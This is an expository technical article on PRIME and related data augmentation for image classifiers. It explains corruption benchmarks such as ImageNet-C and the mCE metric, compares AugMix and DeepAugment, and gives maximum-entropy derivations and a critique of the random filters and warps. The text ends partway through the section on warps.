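# PRIME and related image augmentation: random filters, warps, color maps and sinusoidal noise for robustness to corruptions

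## Image corruptions, the benchmarks that measure them, and earlier augmentation methods

PRIME, short for "primitives of maximum entropy", is a method for training image classifiers, the neural networks that sort photographs into a fixed list of classes (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021). It alters the training photographs with random filters, warps and color changes, and the resulting networks make fewer mistakes on damaged pictures. It targets *common corruptions*, which are degradations such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG artifacts that no adversary designed and that leave the content of a picture recognizable.

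Most such damage barely affects human viewers but severely reduces a classifier's accuracy. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, is the standard test model in this field. After ordinary training on ImageNet, a dataset of roughly 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, it classifies about 76% of clean test photographs correctly. On corrupted copies of the same photographs, its accuracy falls to 39%, according to Modas and colleagues. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still compares its own method with a similar baseline, 39.2%.

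Nobody has a complete explanation of why networks fail on corrupted images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) suggest that the simplest may be that nothing in training requires a network to be robust. Training adjusts the network to predict the labels of the training images, using any regularity that helps. They cite an altered set of handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel revealed the label. A network trained on those images would do poorly on images without the pixel. Real photographs contain subtler regularities, in colors, local textures and very fine patterns, that predict the label well on clean images but can be destroyed by a little noise or blur.

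### ImageNet-C and its CIFAR versions

Most of this research relies on the ImageNet-C test set. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it, applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs at five severities each, which gives 75 corrupted copies of every photograph. The corruptions fall into four groups, and the last column of the table below gives a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on each group, averaged from the per-corruption figures of Modas and colleagues.

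| Group | Corruptions | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (stray colored pixels, as from bit errors) | 26.7% |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | 35.1% |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | 46.0% |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion (local stretching and squeezing), pixelation, JPEG compression | 45.6% |

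The severity of a corruption matters at least as much as its type. The same network scores 60.6% at the mildest level and 18.0% at the harshest. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions and severities to the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are 32×32-pixel color images in 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

Hendrycks and Dietterich say that researchers should not train on the 15 test corruptions. Earlier experiments they cite found that training on one kind of blur does not prepare a network for other kinds, so a high score achieved by training on the test corruptions would overstate the network's robustness to new ones. For tuning, they supply four further corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). The rule still permits training on other distortions, including uniform noise, which looks much like the Gaussian noise in the test set. This is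 one reason for a second test set, ImageNet-C-bar, whose ten corruptions look unlike those of ImageNet-C.

Simulated blur seems to be a fair guide to real blur. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. They gathered no comparable sets for noise, snow or fog, so simulated versions of those might still be a poor guide to the real ones.

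ImageNet-C suits networks trained only on ImageNet. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain many blurry and heavily compressed pictures, so the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to models trained on such collections. The scores of these models have leveled off. Li and colleagues designed six highly artificial distortions as a replacement, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers on them. PRIME and related methods address the older setting, in which the training photographs are mostly clean and the corruptions appear only at test time.

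### Corruption accuracy and mean corruption error

*Clean accuracy* is the share of undamaged test images that a network classifies correctly. *Corruption accuracy* is the plain average of its accuracy over all corruptions and severities, such as the 39% above. Many papers also report the *mean corruption error*, or mCE, which counts errors instead and allows for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. For each corruption $c$, one adds up the error rates $E$ of a network $f$ at severities 1 to 5 and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older and weaker network:

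$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \frac{E_{c,1}(f) + \dots + E_{c,5}(f)}{E_{c,1}(\text{AlexNet}) + \dots + E_{c,5}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

The mCE is the average of the 15 results, written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better.

Suppose the benchmark had only two corruptions, Gaussian noise and brightness. ResNet-50 classifies 29.3% of images correctly under the noise and 68.0% under the brightness change, so its corruption accuracy is about 48.7%. Its error rates are 70.7% and 32.0%, while AlexNet's are 88.6% and 56.5%. Dividing ResNet-50's error rates by AlexNet's gives corruption errors of 79.8 and 56.6, and their mean, 68.2, is the mCE. Because of this division, improvements count for more on corruptions that were easier for AlexNet. Reducing the error rate by ten points lowers the corruption error by 11 for Gaussian noise and by 18 for brightness.

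Over all 15 corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50. Most of this improvement over AlexNet reflects better accuracy on images of every sort. When they subtracted each network's clean error to compare only the error added by corruption, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Newer training recipes and network designs have lowered the ordinary mCE. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists 66.5 for a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a more recent convolutional network.

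Some mCE scores use a baseline other than AlexNet. On the CIFAR sets, researchers usually report the average error without dividing by a baseline's errors. Modas and colleagues ran many of their experiments on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where they divide by the errors of an ordinarily trained network of the same type. Their ImageNet-100 mCE therefore can't be compared directly with an mCE on the full ImageNet-C.

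### Data augmentation: AugMix and DeepAugment

Data augmentation randomly alters training images while keeping their labels, so the network trains on many variants of each image. Mirroring and random cropping are routine. Augmentation for robustness is meant to make the variants diverse enough that the network also becomes insensitive to corruptions absent from the training set.

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) augments training images with stock operations such as rotation, translation and posterizing (reducing the number of color levels). To follow the benchmark's rule, it leaves out operations that might overlap with the benchmark's corruptions: contrast, color, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out a patch of the image.

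1. Draw three chains of operations. Each chain contains one to three randomly chosen operations, and those with an adjustable strength get a random one.
2. Apply each chain to the original image, which yields three altered copies.
3. Average the three copies pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to one. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which in the default setting makes every combination equally likely.
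4. Blend this average with the original. A random number *m* between 0 and 1, from a Beta distribution, sets the share of the original.

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and *m* = 0.4, for instance, the final picture consists of 40% original and 30%, 18% and 12% of the three copies. Long chains of operations add variety but soon make a photograph unrecognizable, so the method averages several short chains and blends the result with the original. This keeps much of the variety while distorting the picture less.

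AugMix also changes the training objective. It makes two blended pictures from each original, and the network produces a prediction for all three, in the form of a probability for every class. The usual classification loss applies to the prediction for the original. A second term, the *JSD loss*, penalizes disagreement among the three predictions $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. With $M$ as their average, it is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

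$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_3\|M]\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\|M] = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{M(y)},$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another and the sum runs over the classes $y$. Three identical predictions give zero. If the network assigns 90% to "dog" and 10% to "cat" for the original and one blended picture, but 30% and 70% for the other, the average is 70% and 30% and the term comes to about 0.19. The label plays no part in this term. It rewards consistency, right or wrong, and the classification loss has to supply the correctness.

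Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method's components separately on CIFAR-10-C, using a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer). Standard training gave an average error of 26.9%. Random chains without blending or the JSD loss lowered it to 17.0%. Adding the JSD loss gave 14.7%, adding blending instead gave 13.1%, and the full method reached 11.2%. The variety from the random chains thus accounted for most of the improvement in this experiment, and blending and the JSD loss each reduced the error further. On ImageNet-C, the full method lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4, while clean error fell slightly, from 23.9% to 22.4%. The 80.6 baseline is higher than the 76.7 reported by Hendrycks and Dietterich, although the architecture and clean error are the same, so mCE values are safest to compare within a single study.

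DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues presented together with the blurry Flickr photographs, distorts each training image by passing it through a network that outputs another image. It uses two such networks: EDSR, which sharpens low-resolution images, and CAE, which compresses images. During each pass, the method randomly disturbs the network, for example by negating some of its weights or setting some of its internal signals to zero. The output still shows the same object, but with odd distortions of color and texture. Each network produces a distorted copy of the whole training set, and the classifier trains on both copies together with the clean images. Combined with AugMix, DeepAugment raised the ImageNet-C accuracy of a ResNet-50 by about 19 percentage points, more than pretraining on roughly a thousand times as much labeled data had achieved. Untrained networks with random weights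 also produced useful distortions, so the image networks don't need to be good at their original tasks.

Modas and colleagues do not dispute that such pipelines work, but they object that the pipelines involve so many unintuitive design choices that nobody can tell which parts matter, and that the more elaborate ones are impractical for large datasets. DeepAugment, for example, has to prepare its distorted images before training starts. The criticism fits DeepAugment better than AugMix. DeepAugment's inventors say they did not choose the disturbances carefully, and it is hard to predict what images a network with negated weights will produce. AugMix comes with an experiment that separates the effects of its components, but the experiment does not explain why operations such as rotation and posterizing were chosen, or how much of the space of possible corruptions the operations cover together.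 PRIME keeps the overall structure of AugMix and replaces its list of operations.

### Spatial frequency and the Fourier transform

PRIME's random filters, and the sinusoidal noise that related methods add to images, are easiest to describe in terms of *spatial frequency*, which is how rapidly brightness or color changes across an image. A sky that darkens gradually toward the horizon is a low-frequency pattern, while the weave of a sweater is a high-frequency one.

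The two-dimensional Fourier transform makes this exact. It rewrites an image as a sum of gratings, which are patterns of regular, wave-like stripes, each with a frequency, a direction and a strength. The result is a grid of numbers the same size as the image. Each position in the grid corresponds to a number of cycles across the image's width and down its height, and the value there gives the grating's strength and the placement of its stripes. The inverse transform adds the gratings to recover the original image, so no information is lost.

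A four-by-four-pixel grayscale image in which every row has the values 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, where 0 is black and 1 is white, is the sum of two parts. One is a uniform gray of 0.5, which has frequency zero. The other is a grating of vertical stripes that alternates between +0.3 and −0.3, the fastest change a pixel grid can hold. All other entries in the Fourier grid are zero. Brightening the image by 0.1 changes only the uniform part. Averaging each pixel with its horizontal neighbor, a crude blur, removes the stripes and leaves plain gray. A *low-pass filter* also removes the stripes, by setting the high-frequency entries to zero before the inverse transform. A *high-pass filter* removes the low frequencies and would keep only the stripes.

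The common corruptions affect different frequencies. Yin and colleagues computed average spectra for CIFAR-10 photographs and for the changes that each corruption makes to them. The photographs concentrate their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so it has a larger share in the high ones than the photographs do. Many of the blurs also act mainly on high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes are mostly in the low frequencies. This is expected for contrast, which scales the variation already in a picture, because most of that variation is low-frequency.

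Both low and high spatial frequencies carry information about an image's class. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy exceeded 30% with only the lowest frequencies, which left simple blobs of color, and 50% with only high frequencies, which left pictures almost invisible to a person. Because these networks were trained on filtered pictures, the experiment doesn't show how heavily an ordinary classifier relies on fine detail. But networks can use that detail, and noise too faint to bother a person can obscure it.

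## Maximum entropy as a rule for choosing random transformations

Modas and colleagues call PRIME's random filters, warps and color changes its *primitives*. The network's training data also depends on how often each kind of transformation within these three families turns up. There are infinitely many small filters, for example, and a program that picks one at random needs a probability distribution over them. Modas and colleagues choose this distribution by the principle of maximum entropy, which means taking the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that satisfy a given set of constraints.

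### The principle

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

A die that always lands on six has zero entropy, while a fair die has entropy ln 6, or about 1.79, the highest possible with six outcomes. Spread-out distributions carry less information than concentrated ones, so maximizing entropy selects the least informative distribution that fits the constraints (*From Physics to Statistics*, 2026).

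Suppose we know only that a die's rolls average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. Many distributions have this average, including one that produces only fours and fives. The maximum-entropy distribution gives a one 5% of the time and a six 35% of the time, with each number about 1.45 times as likely as the number below it. It favors high numbers only as much as the average requires, and every face remains possible. To choose the distribution with only fours and fives, we would have to assume without evidence that the other faces never come up.

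Physicists use the same calculation for a system whose mean energy they know. The result is the *canonical distribution*, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. The entropy maximum is unique, according to *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026), because entropy is strictly concave in the probabilities and the constraints are linear. PRIME applies the canonical distribution to transformations, with a transformation's squared size in place of energy.

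### PRIME's argument

The reasoning of Modas and colleagues has four steps.

1. Nobody can list all corruptions in advance. No formal description of them exists, and there are too many types to include every one in training.
2. Plausible corruptions have limited strength, since the content stays recognizable. Most are also smooth, because most natural processes are.
3. Within those limits, the maximum-entropy distribution is the least biased one and therefore gives the most diverse transformations.
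4. Training on more diverse images makes a network more likely to become insensitive to corruptions absent from its training.

Two parameters express the limits: σ for strength and *K* for smoothness. If *f* is a transformation, μ the distribution that produces it and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of transformations within the limits, the problem is to

$$\text{maximize } H(\mu) = -\int d\mu(f)\,\log \mu(f) \quad \text{subject to } f \in \mathcal{C} \text{ for every } f \text{ that } \mu \text{ can produce.}$$

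This is intractable in general, so Modas and colleagues solve it separately for each primitive. They take the solution for warps from *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero and colleagues, 2021), which used typical deformations of a controlled size to measure how networks respond to them. Filters are the simplest case.

### Why the filter coefficients are Gaussian

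A filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. The weights, or coefficients, form a *K* × *K* grid. PRIME starts from the identity filter, which leaves an image unchanged, and adds a grid ω′ of random coefficients. Call these $w_1, \dots, w_d$, with $d = K^2$, and fix their expected squared norm:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i^2\Big] = d\,\sigma^2 .$$

The task is to find the probability density $p(w)$ with the greatest entropy, given that it integrates to one and meets this condition. Lagrange multipliers turn such a problem into an unconstrained one by attaching a price to each constraint. With multipliers α and β, the quantity to maximize is

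$$-\int p \ln p \, dw \;+\; \alpha\Big(\int p\, dw - 1\Big) \;-\; \beta\Big(\int p \sum_i w_i^2 \, dw - d\sigma^2\Big).$$

At the maximum, a tiny change in $p$ at any point $w$ makes no difference to this quantity. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\ln p(w) - 1 + \alpha - \beta \sum_i w_i^2 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(w) \propto \prod_i e^{-\beta w_i^2}.$$

The density is a product with one factor per coefficient, so the coefficients are independent. Each factor is a Gaussian centered on zero with variance 1/(2β). The *d* variances must add up to *d*σ², so each equals σ².

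Maximizing entropy makes the coefficients independent, with zero mean and equal variances, even though the constraint requires none of these properties, because any departure from them would lower the entropy. The coefficients are Gaussian for the same reason. A single coefficient with variance 1 has an entropy of 1.42 if it is Gaussian and 1.24 if it is uniform. Modas and colleagues use a shorter derivation based on the equipartition theorem of statistical physics, by which every squared term in such a sum receives an equal share of the total on average.

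### From the size of the filter to the change in the image

Whether a picture stays recognizable depends on how much the picture changes, and the size of the coefficients is only a stand-in for that. Modas and colleagues define strength as the expected squared difference between the filtered image and the original *x*. This equals the expected squared norm of ω′ ∗ *x*, the result of applying the random part of the filter alone. Young's convolution inequality then gives

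$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\omega' * x\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|x\|_1^2 \;\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\omega'\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the pixel values and $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ is a sum of squares. Small coefficients therefore guarantee a small change on average.

Large coefficients don't guarantee a large change in the image, because the inequality gives only an upper bound. Suppose the random part has two nonzero coefficients and is applied to a plain gray area of value 0.5. If both are 0.2, the area brightens by 0.2. If one is 0.2 and the other −0.2, they cancel and the area doesn't change, although the norm is the same. The image-augmentation library Albumentations includes a version of PRIME's filter called *StochasticConvolution*. According to its documentation, the weights can be negative and are not normalized, so each draw multiplies the brightness of plain areas by the sum of the filter's coefficients.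 That sum is 1 on average but varies from draw to draw.

The bound is also loose. When the coefficients are independent with mean zero, the cross terms cancel on average, and the expected squared change is $\|x\|_2^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\omega'\|_2^2$, apart from edge effects. For a plain gray image of 224×224 pixels, Young's bound is about 50,000 times larger than this. The formula justifies treating σ as a strength setting better than the bound does, because it shows that doubling σ quadruples the expected squared change in any image.

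Independent coefficients maximize entropy when the constraint is on the filter's norm, a convenient measure of its strength. Fixing the expected change in the image instead gives a different Gaussian distribution, whose coefficients are correlated and depend on the image. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually alike, so a filter whose coefficients share a sign changes the picture far more than one whose coefficients alternate in sign. Under a limit on image change, alternating filters would therefore be more common, and the augmented pictures would vary more in fine detail and less in overall brightness.

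### Diverse coefficients and diverse images

PRIME's derivation maximizes the entropy of the coefficients, not of the images the network trains on. This matters because, for continuous quantities, the distribution with the greatest entropy depends on how one describes them. If a transformation multiplies contrast by a factor between ¼ and 4, with no other constraint, maximum entropy gives a uniform distribution. A distribution uniform in the factor lowers the contrast in one draw out of five, while one uniform in the factor's logarithm lowers it in half of them. Both are "least biased", so the principle doesn't determine which to use. Mathematicians therefore define a maximum-entropy distribution relative to a stated reference measure, as in *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures* (2021). PRIME's reference is ordinary volume in the space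 of coefficients, which is a natural choice but isn't derived from any property of corruptions.

Different coefficients can also produce the same image, because PRIME clips the output of each transformation to the valid color range (Modas, 2022, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, doctoral thesis). Doubling and tripling the brightness of a pale sky, for example, both produce plain white. Clipping removes some of the variety that the coefficients would otherwise produce, and it removes more as the transformations get stronger.

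### Limits on average and limits on every sample

Modas and colleagues state a problem in which every transformation must respect the limits, but they solve one that fixes only the expected norm, which is a property of the whole distribution. Physicists call models that satisfy their constraints exactly *microcanonical* and models that satisfy them on average *canonical*, as defined in *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* (2023).

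An exact constraint leads to a uniform distribution over everything that satisfies it, while a constraint on the average leads to an exponential form that gives every possible outcome some probability, as *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (2025) explains. For filters, fixing the norm exactly would give a uniform distribution over the surface of a sphere in *d* dimensions, and setting a maximum norm would give a uniform distribution over the ball inside it. The Gaussian doesn't limit the norm, so it occasionally produces a filter far larger than intended.

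In high dimensions this hardly matters. *Multiscale Sparse Microcanonical Models* (2018) gives a reason to expect the two kinds of model to converge as the dimension grows, and Petrini and colleagues treat random noise of a fixed total size as equivalent to independent Gaussian noise in every pixel when the image is large. The squared norm of *d* independent Gaussian values has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$. That is 0.4% for noise on a 224×224 color image, but 47% for PRIME's standard filter, which has only nine coefficients. About 3.5% of such filters have more than twice the intended squared norm. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that each picture stays recognizable, which was the reason for limiting strength.

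PRIME also departs from the derivation by drawing σ at random for each transformation, uniformly between zero and a maximum, so that training doesn't rely on a single strength. The filters then follow a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians. Their coefficients are no longer independent, since one large coefficient suggests a large σ and hence other large coefficients. The mixture also has lower entropy than a single Gaussian with the same expected norm, because that Gaussian is the unique maximum. The maximum entropy principle as applied to filters therefore doesn't justify varying the strength, though doing so may well help training.

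### Choices that the principle does not make

Someone has to set the constraints before the maximum-entropy calculation can start. Modas and colleagues chose σ and *K* by looking at transformed images and taking the strongest distortion that kept the content recognizable. They call this choice subjective and explain that semantic preservation is hard to measure. The procedure is reasonable, but the quantity most directly tied to the second step of the argument comes from a few people's judgment of examples.

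Smoothness is also a separate assumption, and maximizing entropy favors less smooth transformations. When Petrini and colleagues fixed only the size of their deformations, fine-grained distortions dominated, so they added a frequency cutoff to remove them. The smoothness assumption also fits some common corruptions badly. Three of the 15 in ImageNet-C are noise, which changes abruptly between neighboring pixels, and pixelation creates sharp edges.

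For color changes, the method used for warps would give weaker coefficients at higher frequencies. Modas and colleagues tried this, found the resulting changes almost imperceptible, and made the variance constant instead. The new distribution still maximizes entropy, but under a different constraint. Every probability density *p* has the greatest entropy among those with the same average value of ln *p*, so maximizing entropy helps justify a distribution only when the constraint is chosen first and has its own justification.

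The principle also does not determine the choice of the three families. Independent Gaussian noise added to each pixel would qualify as a fourth family, and Modas and colleagues mention it as a possible extension. They leave it out because, in their reading, most corruption benchmarks forbid training on additive noise. The thesis also suggests occlusions and random affine or projective transformations.

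Finally, the derivation covers one transformation at a time, whereas PRIME applies several in a row and averages the results. Applying two random filters in sequence, with random parts *a* and *b*, is equivalent to applying a single, larger filter with the random part *a* + *b* + *a* ∗ *b*. The last term contains products of Gaussian numbers, so the larger filter's coefficients are neither Gaussian nor independent, unlike those of the original filters. Modas and colleagues claim the maximum-entropy guarantee only within each primitive and say that the effect of mixing on the overall space is "harder to quantify". In the thesis, Modas calls a formal description of the space of corruptions "an utmost challenge" and probably an ill-posed problem. The case for the combined method therefore rests on measurements of how diverse its images are and how close they come to real corruptions.

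### The generalization bounds

Modas and colleagues present the last step, from diversity to robustness, as an intuition. They add, citing two papers, that maximum-entropy augmentation "comes naturally" from certain information-theoretic bounds.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bound the *generalization error*, the expected gap between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. With *n* training examples *S* and a trained model *W*,

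$$|\text{gen}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2R^2}{n}\, I(S;W)} .$$

*R* reflects how widely the loss can vary and is ½ when the loss counts mistakes. The mutual information *I*(*S*;*W*) measures how much information the trained model contains about its training set. With 1.2 million images, guaranteeing a gap of at most ten percentage points requires the mutual information to be less than about 0.03 bits per image. Modas and colleagues do not estimate it for PRIME, and it can be infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that this happens when the data and the model are continuous and training involves no randomness.

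Xu and Raginsky link their bound to augmentation. If one alters the data before training, for instance by adding noise, the model can't contain more information about the originals than the altered data do, so random transformations might lower the bound. But PRIME blends the original into its pictures, and when it uses the JSD loss it also trains on the unaltered original. The training data then contain all the information about the originals, and this argument yields no reduction. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a low error, since a model that ignores its training data has no gap but guesses at random. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover corruptions that appear only at test time.

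The second paper does allow a mismatch. Masiha, Gohari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification*, prove that

$$\text{gen} \le \sqrt{2R^2\gamma + \frac{2R^2 r}{n}},$$

where *r* is a limit on the mutual information and γ a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the training distribution from the test distribution. More data shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched. Augmentation could help by reducing γ, provided that it makes the training images more like the corrupted test images.

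Making the training images more diverse can increase the divergence in the theorem, which is infinite whenever training includes a kind of image that never occurs in the test. Suppose the test images come in five equally common kinds. Training on just one of them gives a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61, while training on all five and five others gives infinity. The bound is therefore tighter for the narrow training set than for the broad one, and PRIME's argument requires the reverse. Even the finite value is nearly useless, since it allows a gap of 90 percentage points.

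Neither theorem involves the entropy of the transformations, so support for the last step must come from experiments. AugMix's component tests support a loose version of it, since the random chains of operations accounted for most of that method's improvement. In their main experiments, Modas and colleagues vary the primitives, their strength and the mixing but always keep the coefficients Gaussian, so these experiments don't isolate whether *maximum* entropy matters. Training a second network with uniformly distributed filter coefficients of the same variance would test the choice of distribution directly.

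## The three primitives: random filters, smooth warps and color maps

PRIME's filters recompute each pixel from its neighbors, its warps shift parts of the picture, and its color maps replace color values regardless of position. In all three, Modas and colleagues add a random change to the original, so a strength σ of zero leaves the picture unchanged. A larger smoothness parameter *K* allows finer changes, which makes the transformation less smooth. The settings differ between the small CIFAR pictures and the larger ImageNet ones.

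| Primitive | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | *K* = 3, σ up to 4 | *K* = 3, σ up to 4 |
| Warp | *K* = 100, σ from a calculated range | *K* = 500, σ from a calculated range |
| Color map | *K* = 10, σ up to 0.01 | *K* = 500, σ up to 0.05, only 20 frequencies at a time |

The σ values can't be compared between primitives, since they measure filter coefficients, displacements and color shifts, respectively.

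### Random filters

The filtered picture is

$$\omega(x) = x * (\delta + \omega'),$$

where ∗ stands for convolution, δ is the identity filter and ω′ is a *K* × *K* grid of independent Gaussian coefficients with mean zero and variance σ², the distribution derived in the previous section. With *K* = 3, each new pixel is the old one plus a random weighted sum of the nine pixels in the block around it.

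In the earlier striped picture, each row has the values 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2. If the random coefficients are 0.2 for the left neighbor, −0.1 for the pixel itself, 0.3 for the right neighbor and zero for the rest, a bright pixel becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82, and a dark one becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58. The picture is brighter and its stripes are fainter. If the two neighbors' coefficients are −0.2 and −0.3 instead, the pixels become 0.62 and −0.22, so the picture is darker and its stripes are stronger. Clipping then raises the negative value to zero.

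Modas and colleagues call the filters *spectral* transformations because a filter multiplies every grating in a picture by a factor that depends on the grating's frequency and direction. In the example, the brightening filter multiplies the uniform gray by 1.4 and the stripes by 0.4, while the darkening filter does the opposite. Nine coefficients determine the factors for all gratings, so similar gratings get similar factors. A larger filter can give similar gratings more different factors, and in this sense a larger *K* allows finer detail.

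The family contains every possible 3×3 filter, including blurs, sharpeners and edge detectors. But each new pixel depends only on the original pixel and its immediate neighbors, so a single filter can't produce a wide blur.

### Filters at full strength

Modas and colleagues say the identity part keeps the output close to the original picture, but this holds only for weak filters. At σ = 4, the random part has an expected squared norm of 9 × 16 = 144, compared with 1 for the identity. A blur that replaces each pixel with the average of its 3×3 block is much milder. Its difference from the identity has a squared norm of 0.89, which is typical of random filters with σ around 0.3.

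PRIME's formula does not rescale the random coefficients to preserve brightness. In a plain gray area, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.5(1 + *s*), where *s* is the sum of the nine coefficients and has a standard deviation of 3σ, or 12 at full strength (σ = 4). The result stays between black and white only if *s* lies between −1 and 1, which happens in 7% of draws at full strength. Since PRIME draws σ uniformly between 0 and 4, it happens in 24% of draws overall.

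In another 38% of draws, 1 + *s* is negative, so every plain area comes out below zero and clipping turns it black. In the remaining 38%, mid-gray turns white, though darker areas may keep some of their shading.

Edges can survive even when plain areas do not. Suppose a strong filter, with the identity included, has weights of −4, 4 and −2 for the left neighbor, the pixel itself and the right neighbor. The weights add up to −2, so plain areas of 0.2 and 0.6 both turn black. If the darker area is on the left, the first bright pixel at the boundary becomes −4 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4, which leaves a thin gray line on a black background. If the brighter area is on the left, the boundary disappears.

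Modas and colleagues judged by eye that σ = 4 preserves the content of a picture. That is plausible for objects with clear outlines, but a strong filter removes much of the shading and can remove some of the outlines. PRIME later blends the filtered picture with the original, which restores some of this information.

For ImageNet, Modas and colleagues also considered 5×5 and 7×7 filters. They found that these could still preserve the content, but that slight changes in σ might destroy it. This is partly because the standard deviation of *s* is *K*σ, so larger filters are stronger at the same σ. To match the total strength of a 3×3 filter at σ = 4, a 5×5 filter needs σ = 2.4 and a 7×7 filter needs about 1.7.

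The version in Albumentations allows for this by dividing its strength setting by *K*. Albumentations' *Release 2.4.4* (September 2, 2026) introduced it with a default strength of at most 1. For a 3×3 filter, a strength of 1 gives σ = 1/3, and matching PRIME's maximum would take a strength of 12. Plain mid-gray stays within the valid range in 68% of draws at the library's default maximum, compared with 7% at PRIME's maximum. An experiment with the library's defaults would therefore test a much gentler method than the published one.

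The two versions also treat the edges of a picture differently. Filtering a border pixel requires values from outside the picture. According to Albumentations, PRIME's code sets these to zero, whereas Albumentations mirrors the picture by default. With zeros, only six of the nine weights count along a side and four in a corner, so a picture of uniform color gets a one-pixel frame of a different brightness. The frame takes up 12% of a CIFAR picture but less than 2% of a 224×224 one.

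### Smooth warps

A warp changes where each pixel gets its color:

$$\tau(x)(r) = x\big(r + \tau'(r)\big).$$

The new picture has at position *r* the color that the original has at *r* + τ′(*r*). Positions run from 0 to 1 across the picture and down it. The horizontal and vertical parts of the displacement τ′ are independent random sums of the same form,

$$\sum_{i^2+j^2\le K^2}\beta_{ij}\,\sin(\pi i r_1)\sin(\pi j r_2), \qquad \beta_{ij}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{i^2+j^2}\right).$$

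Each term, or mode, has *i* half-waves across the image and *j* down it. The mode with *i* = *j* = 1 shifts the middle of the image most, and the shift shrinks toward the borders. With *i* = 2 and *j* = 1, the left and right halves move in opposite directions. The borders stay in place because all the sines are zero there.

The point *r* + τ′(*r*) usually falls between pixels, so bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels, giving more weight to the nearer ones. A point halfway between two pixels with values 0.2 and 0.6 gets 0.4. Petrini and colleagues, from whom PRIME takes these warps, also tried Gaussian weights and found that the choice of interpolation method mattered only for displacements well below one pixel.

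Petrini and colleagues are physicists, and they derived the distribution much as one would for a physical system at a given temperature. They measured the size of a deformation by its gradient:

$$\|\nabla\tau\|^2 = \int_{[0,1]^2}\big((\nabla\tau_u)^2+(\nabla\tau_v)^2\big)\,du\,dv,$$

where $\tau_u$ and $\tau_v$ are the horizontal and vertical displacements. The gradient is large where neighboring points move by different amounts. Shifting a whole region together adds little to the norm, while pulling neighboring points apart adds a lot. In terms of the sine coefficients, $C_{ij}$ for the horizontal part and $D_{ij}$ for the vertical one, the norm is

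$$\|\nabla\tau\|^2=\frac{\pi^2}{4}\sum_{i,j}\,(i^2+j^2)\,(C_{ij}^2+D_{ij}^2).$$

They then maximized entropy while fixing the expected value of this sum. As with the filters, this gives independent Gaussian coefficients, and every squared term contributes equally on average. Each squared coefficient in the sum is multiplied by $i^2+j^2$, so its variance must be $T/(i^2+j^2)$ to keep the contributions equal. *T* corresponds to temperature, because a higher *T* means larger random movements. PRIME writes σ² for *T* and *K* for the cutoff, which Petrini and colleagues call *c*.

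The overall displacement δ, as a root mean square in pixels, follows for a picture of *n* × *n* pixels from

$$\delta^2 \approx \frac{\pi}{4}\,n^2\,T\ln c .$$

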